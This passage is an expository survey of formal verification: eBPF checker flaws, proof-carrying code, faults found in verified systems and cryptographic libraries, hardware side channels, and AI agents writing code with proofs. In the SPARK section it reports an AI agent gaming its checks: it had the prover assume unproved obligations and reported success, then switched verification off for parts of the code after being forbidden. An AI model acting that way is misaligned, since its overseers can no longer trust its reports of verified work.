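The call returns the number of bytes written, or a negative number if it fails. The second trace starts at byte n and takes up at most 800 − n bytes, so it ends by byte 800 and the program is safe. But the checker tracks n and 800 − n separately, each with a range of 0 to 800. It adds the two ranges, gets 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program.

### Errors in the checker

A wrong range can let an attack through. In CVE-2017-16995, a program put the 32-bit pattern for −1 into a 64-bit register. The processor filled the upper half with zeros, which made the value 4,294,967,295, but the checker recorded −1. The program then compared the register with −1. The checker treated the two as always equal, so it never examined the branch for unequal values. At run time the processor took that branch, where the attacker could put any code.

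In two later flaws, CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2021-3490, the checker computed wrong 32-bit ranges, which let programs read and write kernel memory. By default, most Linux distributions now stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. This reduces the danger, but it also means the distributions no longer rely on the checker alone against hostile producers.

Several groups have tried to verify parts of the checker. One tool, Agni, translates the kernel's C code for value tracking into logical formulas and uses automatic solvers to look for errors. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that it has proved the arithmetic and branch rules sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. Linux's developers now run Agni in their regular tests.

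Agni's theorem guarantees that the summary includes every value that can occur, but it does not require the summary to be consistent on a branch that the program can never take. Suppose a register has the range 0 to 15 and the pattern 1111, so its value is exactly 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the checker used only the range, so it analyzed the impossible branch and computed a range from 15 to 10. It then reset the range to allow any value, and could reject the program for an error in code that never runs.

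Errors of this kind did not make accepted programs unsafe, but one led the checker to reject valid programs, which cut network connections across an entire cluster of servers. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised a quick test for such contradictions that slowed checking by about 1.5 percent on average. Linux has adopted the test's main component, which they verified with Lean and an automatic solver.

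As of 2024, nobody had comprehensively verified the checker, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), which attributes this to the checker's many features and the large changes in every kernel release. A proof of the checker would also not cover the functions that eBPF programs can call. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) warns that developers keep adding functions that bypass the checker's limits and guarantees. It proposes writing extensions in a safe language instead, as Jia and colleagues did with Rust.

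### Proving it to the kernel

Another response to false rejections is to bring back proof-carrying code for the cases where the ranges are too crude. Hao Sun outlined this idea in 2024, and *Prove It to the Kernel*, presented at the operating systems conference SOSP in 2025, turned it into a working system called BCF. It works as follows:

1. The eBPF checker can't show that a safety condition holds on some path. It pauses and sends out a formula stating that the program takes this path and the condition fails.
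2. An automatic solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can't be true.
3. A proof checker in the kernel checks the proof. If it is valid, the eBPF checker corrects its ranges and continues.

For the two stack traces, the formula is in essence:

`0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800`

Cai and colleagues traced the proof, which has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only show that n stays the same when the processor converts it from 32 to 64 bits and back. The rest simplify the sum to 800 and show that 800 > 800 is false.

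In another test, the kernel with BCF loaded 1,226 of 1,588 files of eBPF programs from real projects. Checking a proof took about 12 to 13 microseconds in 98.6 percent of cases, and a median of 110 microseconds for the few larger proofs. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, has the compiler produce the proofs in advance, as code producers did in Necula and Lee's system. Together, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF have enabled the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it previously rejected.

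However, BCF adds about 5,000 lines of C to the trusted computing base, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in them. The most striking bug made the proof checker accept any equation in one type of step. Steps of this type made up 7.2 percent of all steps in the proofs for BCF's own test programs, and the valid proof about the stack traces contains one.

Another bug was a rule for comparing two products, y·a < x·a. Among ordinary integers, with a = 2, this implies y < x. In signed eight-bit arithmetic, 64·2 wraps round to −128, so for y = 64 and x = 0 the comparison is true although 64 is greater than 0. Since anything follows from a false statement, the researchers could use this rule to build a 13-step proof that BCF accepted for every formula. An attacker could have attached it to an unsafe program. (BCF was a set of patches to Linux in these experiments, so ordinary machines were presumably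 not at risk.)

The researchers proved in Lean that their replacement, Keel, accepts a proof only if the formula is impossible. They also proved that its C code has no memory errors and that its running time grows at most linearly with the size of the input. The proof connecting the C code to its specification is 52,398 lines long. AI tools helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. Keel loaded the same 1,226 files as BCF, rejected the forged proofs and was 1.3 times as fast overall.

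The kernel still has to trust the C compiler and the eBPF checker that produces the formulas. Keel would not have stopped the 2017 attack, because the eBPF checker skipped the dangerous branch and so would not have produced a formula about it.

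## What has gone wrong in verified systems?

The 2017 eBPF attack succeeded because the kernel's checker recorded a wrong value, and no proof covered that part of the checker at the time. A fault that a proof misses can lie in the specification, in code the proof leaves out, in the trusted computing base, or in the behavior of the real machine. A hostile producer will look for faults in the same places, so the record of past faults is useful to anyone who must run its code.

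### Wrong or missing specifications

In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*. Part of it concerns WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, and the handshake in which a phone and a router agree on a session key. The proof, written on paper and not machine-checked, showed that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it shares the key with. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to decrypt WPA2 traffic anyway:

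1. The router sends the third of the handshake's four messages. The phone installs the key, sets its packet counter to 0, replies and starts sending data.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and sets the counter back to 0.

To encrypt a packet, the phone computes a string of bits called a keystream from the key and the counter, then flips each bit of the packet where the keystream has a 1. After the reset, new packets use the same keystreams as old ones. Suppose the keystream is 1011 and the two packets that share it are 0110 and 0011. The attacker sees 1101 and 1000. These differ in exactly the positions where the original packets differ, so anyone who can guess one packet can work out the other.

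The 2005 theorem is still true because the attacker never learns the key. The theorem did not limit how often a phone may install the key. If the specification had included the ordinary safety property "never use a counter value twice with the same key", someone could have proved or refuted it.

A similar gap turned up in machine-checked software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers. An IronFleet client resends its request if it gets no answer, so the server has to recognize duplicates and carry out each request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed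 verification, even though it could have deducted a resent payment of 60 twice.

IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. They added a code comment saying so. That seems a reasonable defence of the theorem, but someone building a payment service on IronFleet would probably have assumed it provided the guarantee.

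The specification fault in Chapar was a naming mistake in a test program. The program was supposed to check that anyone who can see the post "Uploaded" can also see the photo that came before it, but the programmer wrote the post's name where the photo's name should have been. As written, the program checked that the post was not empty just after establishing that it read "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

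### Unverified code around the verified part

Fonseca and colleagues read the three systems' code and ran them with a tool that lost, duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
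| The verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang, and others corrupted data. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for them inside a client's text, so a client could hide a second command in the argument of the first. Verdi also deleted its old disk snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

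Chapar's proof was valid for a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its linking code used UDP, a protocol that may lose or repeat messages. When the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again, overwriting a newer one.

One of Verdi's bugs is harder to classify because it occurred in verified code. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server built a list of the missing entries with a function that called itself once per entry, and ran out of stack memory. The function's proof covered the list it returns but assumed there would always be enough memory to return it.

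The best-known evidence on where faults lie comes from compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several results. Csmith avoids all of them, so each program has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared checksums of the program's variables. If one version's checksum differed from the majority, they suspected a bug in the compiler that produced it.

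"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for at least one.

CompCert, the verified compiler from the last section, was among them. For the C expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, where x is an unsigned number, it produced code that returned 0. The right answer is 1, because `1 && x` is a signed 0 or 1, and −1 is below both. Read as an unsigned 32-bit number, −1 would be 4,294,967,295, and the comparison would fail. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, which worked out such conversions before the verified passes began. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover these conversions.

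Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code bugs.

### Faults in the trusted computing base

Two more CompCert bugs came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve stack memory, the compiler wrote an instruction that subtracts 44,432 from an address. The instruction has only 16 bits for this number, enough for −32,768 to 32,767, but the model omitted that limit, so the proof succeeded despite the error. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no one got a faulty program. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have turned the subtraction into an addition of 21,104.

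IronFleet's tools had a worse fault. Its build program ran the verifier on each file and searched the output for a line reporting the number of errors. If the solver that does the proving crashed, the verifier still printed "0 errors" and then added a second line about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the "0 errors" line. IronFleet was also distributed with a 64-bit solver and 32-bit libraries, which made the solver crash. Together, these faults made the build program accept every program, including one whose specification was "false".

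Neither of these faults was in a proof checker, though proof checkers have had bugs too. The tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the scripts and error handling around the provers, which get much less attention than the provers themselves.

A more recent case involves Lean and a program that AI agents wrote. Ten agents had built lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems covers all data smaller than one gigabyte:

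`decompress(compress(data)) = data`

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent, Claude, attacked a version of zlib verified in Lean. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it believed to be perfect, and also removed an optional link to the ordinary C version of zlib. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed slightly altered inputs to other programs and check for crashes. It also used tools that detect invalid memory accesses and wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known zlib vulnerabilities. In about 19 hours the fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs and found four inputs that crashed the program.

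None of the runs revealed a memory fault in lean-zip's own code. The crashes exposed two other problems, both outside the code that the proofs covered.

The serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and reads up to 2^64 − 1 bytes from a file into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger this, because its header can specify any size. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and the developers had a fix waiting for approval when kirancodes.me described it.

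The other problem was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser passes the size listed in a header to the runtime without comparing it with the size of the file. If a small file's header lists a size of several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and stops. The standard `unzip` program compares the two sizes. The agents had proved theorems about compression and decompression but none about the parser.

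Both faults involve the same size check as the payment example. The parser lacked it, and the runtime did arithmetic that can wrap around on a number from an untrusted source.

### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software began a public dispute about what counts as verified code. Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal relies on. Its programmers write in Rust, and a tool called Hax translates the code into F*, where they prove that it can't crash and that it matches a specification. Symbolic Software, which sells security reviews, published the first criticism on 5 February in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026).

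The early findings were in unverified code. One was in hpke-rs, a related library that numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter. After 4,294,967,296 messages, the counter silently returns to 0 and the library reuses values that must be unique, the same weakness as in WPA2. Another was a byte-order error in code for less common processors that caused decryption failures in Signal.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen a week later. He acknowledged two faults, one of them his own mistake, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He pointed out that libcrux was still in pre-release and only partly verified. He compared it with HACL*, an older library he had worked on. HACL* has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors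 in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the stubs.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) lists three faults, all in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The easiest to follow concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits and later expands them again. The standard's formula for expanding x, rounded down, is:

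`(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d`

Adding half the divisor before dividing makes the result round to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification always added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for compression. With d = 4 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gave 104. (Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input. That is true for most values of d that ML-KEM uses, but with d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.)

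In the second fault, the specification left out a conversion and added two polynomials stored in incompatible forms. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, always fit in one bit.

The Rust code was right in both places where the specification was wrong, so these errors harmed no user. But correct code can't have a valid proof that it meets a wrong specification. If F* had checked the proof, the check would have failed and someone would have found the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, F* did not check it because the build settings "admitted" the relevant modules, which means that F* accepted their statements without checking the proofs. The settings admitted some modules because checking them was slow, and no automated run in the repository ever turned the slow checks on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module with the false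 lemma as fully verified.

Bhargavan writes that the guarantees extend only to verified modules. By that standard an admitted module isn't verified, so his statement would be true but the status page would be wrong. He also writes that all the code must be reverified before any change is merged, which is hard to reconcile with the settings Symbolic Software quotes. The critics have a commercial interest, and the two firms were already in dispute over how the first faults were reported. But the critics cite particular lines of public code, so anyone can check their claims, and they seem to be right on this point.

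Later that month Symbolic Software (2026) reported three faults in ML-DSA, a related method for digital signatures. In two of them the running code departed from the standard, and Cryspen fixed both in March. The third was a wrong description of a processor's multiplication instruction. The proofs took this description as an axiom, so the error undermined them just as the false multiplication rule did in BCF.

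*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the critics' full paper, lists 13 faults in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but judged that the two projects differ in how well they document the gaps and how regularly they run the proofs. By April, the count in Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had reached 16 faults across six projects, and the critics had turned to Hax itself. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that 58.4 percent of libcrux's ML-KEM code has proofs that are actually checked.

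A host's owner can guard against this failure fairly easily by running the checker on the delivered proofs and rejecting any that contain an admitted step. In proof-carrying code, the host always ran the checker itself.

### What an instruction-set model leaves out

Proofs about machine code depend on a definition of the processor's instruction set, and that definition omits how long each instruction takes. Two runs that differ only in timing are identical in the model, so a proof of noninterference does not cover the difference.

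An attacker who can time memory reads can learn about another program's secrets through the processor's cache, a small, fast store that holds copies of recently used memory. Suppose a spy program fills the cache with its own data, and then a second program reads a memory location that depends on a secret. This read pushes some of the spy's data out of the cache. When the spy runs again, it times its own reads, and the slow one shows roughly which location the second program used.

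Arithmetic can leak secrets in the same way, since some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. According to a talk at the OpenSSL Conference, libcrux's developers forbid their source code to divide, compare or branch on secret values, or to use them to choose a position in an array. While verifying their version of ML-KEM, they discovered that several existing implementations divided secret numbers, a vulnerability now known as KyberSlash. But their rules apply to Rust source, and a compiler can add branches when it translates that source into machine code.

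Speculative execution causes a subtler leak, which researchers published in 2018 under the name Spectre. Suppose array `a` has 16 entries and a program contains this line:

`if i < 16 then y := b[64·a[i]]`

An attacker supplies i = 5,000. To save time, the processor predicts that the bounds check will succeed and runs ahead. It reads whatever lies at `a[5000]`, say a secret 7, and then reads `b[7 * 64]`, which is `b[448]`. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, but the data from `b[448]` stays in the cache. The attacker times reads of `b[0]`, `b[64]`, `b[128]` and so on, finds that `b[448]` is fast, and divides 448 by 64 to get 7. In the instruction-set model, the program never reads `a[5000]`, so a proof that it stays inside the array is correct.

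Rowhammer also breaks the model's assumption that memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in tightly packed rows. If a program reads the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from a neighbouring row and flip bits there. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used this to escape from Native Client. They loaded code that the checker had correctly accepted, then flipped bits in it until a jump used a register that the code had not masked. RockSalt's proof concerned a different version of Native Client, but it also assumes that the code stays unchanged, so such an attack would defeat it too. Heiser likewise says of seL4 that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave.

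### Time protection in seL4

The seL4 team is trying to bring timing into its confidentiality proof. Its method, called time protection, has the kernel remove the traces that one security domain leaves for the next. Sison describes three measures:

- The kernel divides the large cache outside the processor core, so that each domain has its own part.
- When it switches domains, it resets the small caches and other hidden state inside the core to fixed contents.
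- It then waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.

The wait is necessary because the reset can take longer if the previous domain wrote more data. If the reset takes between 10 and 30 microseconds, the kernel always waits the full 30.

It is possible to prove that one domain's timings don't depend on another's secrets without knowing how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers rarely publish in full. The only assumption required is that timing depends solely on state that the kernel has divided between domains or reset. Each domain then runs under the same conditions whatever the previous one did.

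The team published a formal definition in 2023 and has implemented time protection on several processors, but the proof was still in progress in July 2026. Part of the proof must show that the kernel's own references stay within a fixed set of addresses, since the kernel could otherwise leave traces in the wrong part of the cache. The team must then prove that the result for the specification also holds for the C code.

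Communication between domains makes this harder. Suppose a secret domain may read messages from a public one through a shared page of memory, but must reveal nothing to it. Reading the page changes what is in the cache, which the public domain can measure. Even wiping the page leaves a trace. Copying the messages to separate memory avoids the problem but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. The team is now working with an open RISC-V processor whose cache can be reset one part at a time.

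Time protection acts when the kernel switches domains, so it would not help a browser that runs an untrusted module inside its own process. It also depends on the chip. If some hidden part of the core keeps its state through the reset, the theorem does not apply to that chip.

### How fair is the comparison?

None of these faults contradicts a theorem that a checker had accepted and whose assumptions were true. This is partly true by definition, because we would attribute any such fault to the assumptions. The counts also depend on which parts each study treats as verified. Kobeissi includes wrong specifications in the verified part and finds four faults there, while Fonseca and colleagues treat specifications as part of the trusted computing base. A more useful question is how hard people searched for faults in the verified code itself.

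The strongest evidence on whether verified code has bugs comes from Csmith, a tool that generates C programs to test compilers. Yang and colleagues designed it to find bugs in optimization passes, which CompCert's developers had proved correct, and it found such bugs in every other compiler tested. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so it could have missed bugs involving those features.

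Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, 12 of 555 bugs were in the protocols. But the unverified systems had far more features and users, and the researchers warn against comparing the totals.

The result of the 105.8 million runs on lean-zip is good evidence for writing parsers in a memory-safe language, but less direct evidence for proving them correct. The detectors looked for memory faults, which Lean prevents in most programs, even those without proofs. The theorem above also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, while the fuzzers mostly supplied damaged or hostile files. bshastry, who compared implementations of ML-KEM over about 181 million runs, notes more generally that the number of runs measures coverage and not correctness.

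Jones (2017) raised a different objection in a mailing-list thread about the Fonseca study, arguing that verification should be compared with other methods given the same resources. The 11 person-years that went into seL4's first proof would have allowed a great deal of testing and review, and none of these studies measured what that would have achieved. This gap in the evidence is serious for programs with honest authors, but it matters less for hostile code, where passing tests is weak evidence anyway.

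Fonseca and colleagues give another reason to expect few faults in verified code. A bug can survive there only if someone makes a mistake in the program and a matching one in the specification or the tools. Honest mistakes rarely match. Cryspen's rounding error had no counterpart in the Rust code, so running the proof would have exposed it. A hostile producer who also writes the specification can deliberately put matching flaws in it and the program.

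The practical lesson for owners of verified systems is to test the interfaces. In the Fonseca study, the faulty interfaces usually had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers wrote tests for those interfaces, without testing any verified code, and detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

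## Can AI write software together with its proof?

Specialists spent years on the proofs of seL4 and CompCert, and most software has no proof because few owners would pay for one. Language models can now write much of a proof, often along with the program. A proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof, so in principle a host can accept both the program and its proof from an untrusted model.

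### The generate-and-check loop

The usual method has four steps:

1. A person writes the specification, or reviews one that a model has drafted.
2. A model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The proof checker accepts the proof or returns an error, often with the statement that remains unproved.
4. The model revises the program or the proof and tries again, until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

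Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a short routine that shows how this works. It is a simplified part of ML-KEM, the key-agreement method from the last section, and computes the remainder of x after division by 3,329. It uses no division instruction:

`q := (x · 1290168) shifted right by 32 bits`
`x := x − 3329 · q`

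The shift divides by 2^32 and drops the fraction. The constant 1,290,168 is 2^32 / 3,329 rounded up. The specification requires that, for every x below 6,658, no step overflows and the result is the correct remainder.

Suppose a model rounds down instead and writes 1,290,167. It can still prove that no step overflows, but not the statement about the remainder, which is false for x = 3,329. The product there is 4,294,965,943, just below 2^32, so q is 0 and the routine returns 3,329 instead of 0. This is the only one of the 6,658 permitted inputs that gives a wrong result, and a test on 1,000 different random inputs would miss it 85 percent of the time. The model corrects the constant and completes the proof.

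As in proof-carrying code, the host doesn't have to trust the producer or any lemma it invented. The trusted computing base still includes the specification, the proof checker, any tool that translates the code into the form the proof is about, and, for proofs about source code, the compiler.

A weak specification does the most damage in a program's public functions, which outside code can call. If the specification above had covered only x below 3,329, the checker would have accepted the wrong constant. This would be harmless inside a larger verified program, because any code that called the routine would need a proof that x stays below 3,329. Nobody checks outside callers for this, so Ho and colleagues have people review the specifications of the public functions and leave the internal ones to the agents.

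### Single functions

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on the second step, writing code with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

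In Dafny and Verus, the model adds loop conditions and hints to its program, and an automatic solver searches for the proof. In Lean, the model must write the proof itself, though it can call small programs that find routine steps. This probably explains much of the gap, but the three sets also contain different problems. Dafny is more convenient, but a host that uses it has a larger trusted computing base, which includes the solver.

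Adding an English description of the task to the formal one made no significant difference to the results. The success rate on a narrower task, pure verification in Dafny, had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

Lean results have improved too. *VeriBase* (2026) describes an automated system, built on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, that verified 3,835 of 4,191 programming exercises in Lean, or 92 percent. Bursuc and colleagues used different tasks, so the rise from their 2025 figure of 27 percent is only a rough measure of progress, but it is large enough to make that figure a poor guide to what models can do now.

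A benchmark score also depends on how much the model has to write. According to *P³* (2026), DafnyBench supplies the code and the specification and leaves only the proof to the model. The vericoding benchmark supplies only the specification. Verina and Clever start from an informal description, so the model has to write the specification too. A proof checker can't grade that part, because it has nothing to compare the specification with.

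### Whole repositories

The many functions in a real program depend on one another, and so do their proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 43 real software projects translated into Lean. Thirteen already had formal specifications in another language. For the other 30, which were Python libraries, a model drafted specifications from the documentation and tests, and people reviewed the drafts. AI agents had to satisfy 2,705 specifications in total.

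In a ledger of bank accounts, one specification requires that creating an account that does not yet exist gives it a balance of 0. By itself, this would allow a routine that also deletes every other account whenever someone opens a new one. For the Python projects, Ye and colleagues therefore made sure that several specifications constrain each function.

The agents had 90 minutes per project. In one mode they wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they received working code and wrote only the proofs. The table gives the number of projects in which an agent proved every specification.

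| Model | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code, and it finished 27 of 43 projects. Its failures must be concentrated in a minority of projects, because if each specification had an independent 87.3 percent chance, Dijkstra's formula p^N would put the chance of finishing an average project, which has 63 specifications, at about 1 in 5,000. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left to prove.

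Ye and colleagues attribute such clusters to a few missing invariants, conditions that every function in the project preserves. An agent that misses an invariant can't prove any specification that depends on it. They also measured how long a chain of supporting lemmas each specification needed in a successful proof. Other runs proved 83.9 percent of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 50.6 percent of those with a chain of four or more. Finding these invariants still seems to be the hard part for agents, as finding a loop condition was in Hoare's division proof.

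The 90-minute limit lowers some of the scores, since both Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out. The benchmark also leaves out concurrent programs, where several activities overlap, because they were hard to translate into Lean. Many of the systems in earlier sections are concurrent.

In five cases, an agent finished more of the proofs by replacing the project's algorithm with a simpler one. Its versions met all 250 specifications, while agents that had to use the original code proved 201. The replacements were correct but less efficient, and no specification limited their running time. An owner who cares about speed would have to specify it or measure it separately.

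### Security software in Ada/SPARK

Benchmarks come with reviewed specifications, but someone who wants a new program usually has only a standard written in English. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, gave agents this harder task. The agents wrote cryptographic algorithms, a secure messaging client and several network protocols in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification. They wrote all the code, specifications, tests and proofs, while Philipp chose the general approach and reviewed the results.

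SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, which uses automatic solvers, discharged 49,280 proof obligations, including 5,039 for a hash map that a person wrote. The agent wrote Isabelle proofs for two obligations that the solvers couldn't handle.

The guarantees included in the total vary widely in strength. Functional correctness proofs exist for the hash functions, the AES cipher and X25519, a method for agreeing on a key. For every post-quantum algorithm and every network protocol as a whole, the main guarantee is that the code has no run-time errors, so it may still compute the wrong result.

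It sometimes did. SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

`HASH(K, H, X, session_id)`

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. The agent's code swapped H and X. GNATprove proved every obligation because none of them concerned the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also succeeded because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

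The agent's code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. The code passed all its proofs and matched the official test values for that version. Only the test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

A third problem was that the agent bypassed verification. When it could not prove some obligations for ML-KEM, it inserted a command that makes GNATprove assume a statement without proof, and then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this, but the agent later switched verification off for parts of the code instead. Some code, such as the networking code, legitimately needs that exemption, so an automatic ban was impractical and a person had to check the agent's work even though a machine checked the proofs.

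### Rust code through Lean

Ho and colleagues let agents write the proofs too, but put more of their own effort into the specifications. They worked on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses, which Microsoft is gradually moving from C to Rust. They verified parts already in use, such as ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, and wrote and verified experimental versions of other algorithms.

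Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into mathematical functions in Lean. Rust's ownership rules make this much easier than it would be for C. While one part of a safe Rust program can change a piece of data, no other part can use it. The translated functions can therefore return new values instead of changing memory, and the proof does not have to track which addresses overlap. Every step that could overflow becomes one that either returns a value or fails, and the proof has to show that it never fails.

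The finished development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, about 14 to 1. It proves that the code never crashes and computes what the standards require. The team found minor flaws in SymCrypt's deployed code in the process.

The specifications follow the published standards almost line by line, so a reviewer can compare them side by side. If a standard uses a loop, the specification uses the same loop, even when a shorter formula would make the proof easier. The team also runs the specifications on official test values. Such a test would probably have caught the rounding error in Cryspen's specification.

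A specification can match its standard and still be wrong if the standard contains a mistake, so the team proved facts about the specifications themselves. ML-KEM, for example, uses a transformation to multiply polynomials quickly. The standard gives the algorithm and describes its purpose informally, and the Lean proof confirms that the algorithm serves that purpose. Another proof confirms the standard's limit on how often decryption fails by chance.

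The owner still has to trust the Rust compiler, Charon, Aeneas, and hand-written descriptions of certain processor instructions and library functions. The proofs do not cover timing.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind removed the compiler from this list in a project on the messaging app Signal. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that their system, AlphaProof Code, had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

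The work had three main stages, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes:

1. Agents wrote a formal description of the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of a Linux program.
2. People and agents wrote specifications of Signal's cryptography, and agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol.
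3. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that the machine code behaves as the specifications require.

The total is about 6.5 million lines, although Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million". Either is far more than a person could read. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. That is about ten times as many as in Appel's foundational system, which proved only memory safety. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification.

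The theorems cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages. They also show that someone who steals keys can't decrypt earlier messages, and that later messages become secure again once the thief loses access. If the cryptographic building blocks are sound, these results limit the chance that an attacker with ordinary computers succeeds. A separate proof deals with a future attacker who has a quantum computer, but it covers only the secrecy of the opening exchange. That proof is symbolic, which means it assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key.

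The verified program was much smaller than the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team linked libsignal, Signal's own library, to a small command-line program and verified the result for one-to-one conversations. The proof leaves out key generation. A predictable key would let an attacker read messages even if the rest of the code were correct.

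The proof also replaces the low-level cryptographic components with assumptions about what they do, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out. Signal relies on libcrux, so the faults that Symbolic Software reported in that library may lie in code this proof assumes is correct. Proofs about libcrux and Signal would support each other only if they used the same specification for the boundary between the library and Signal.

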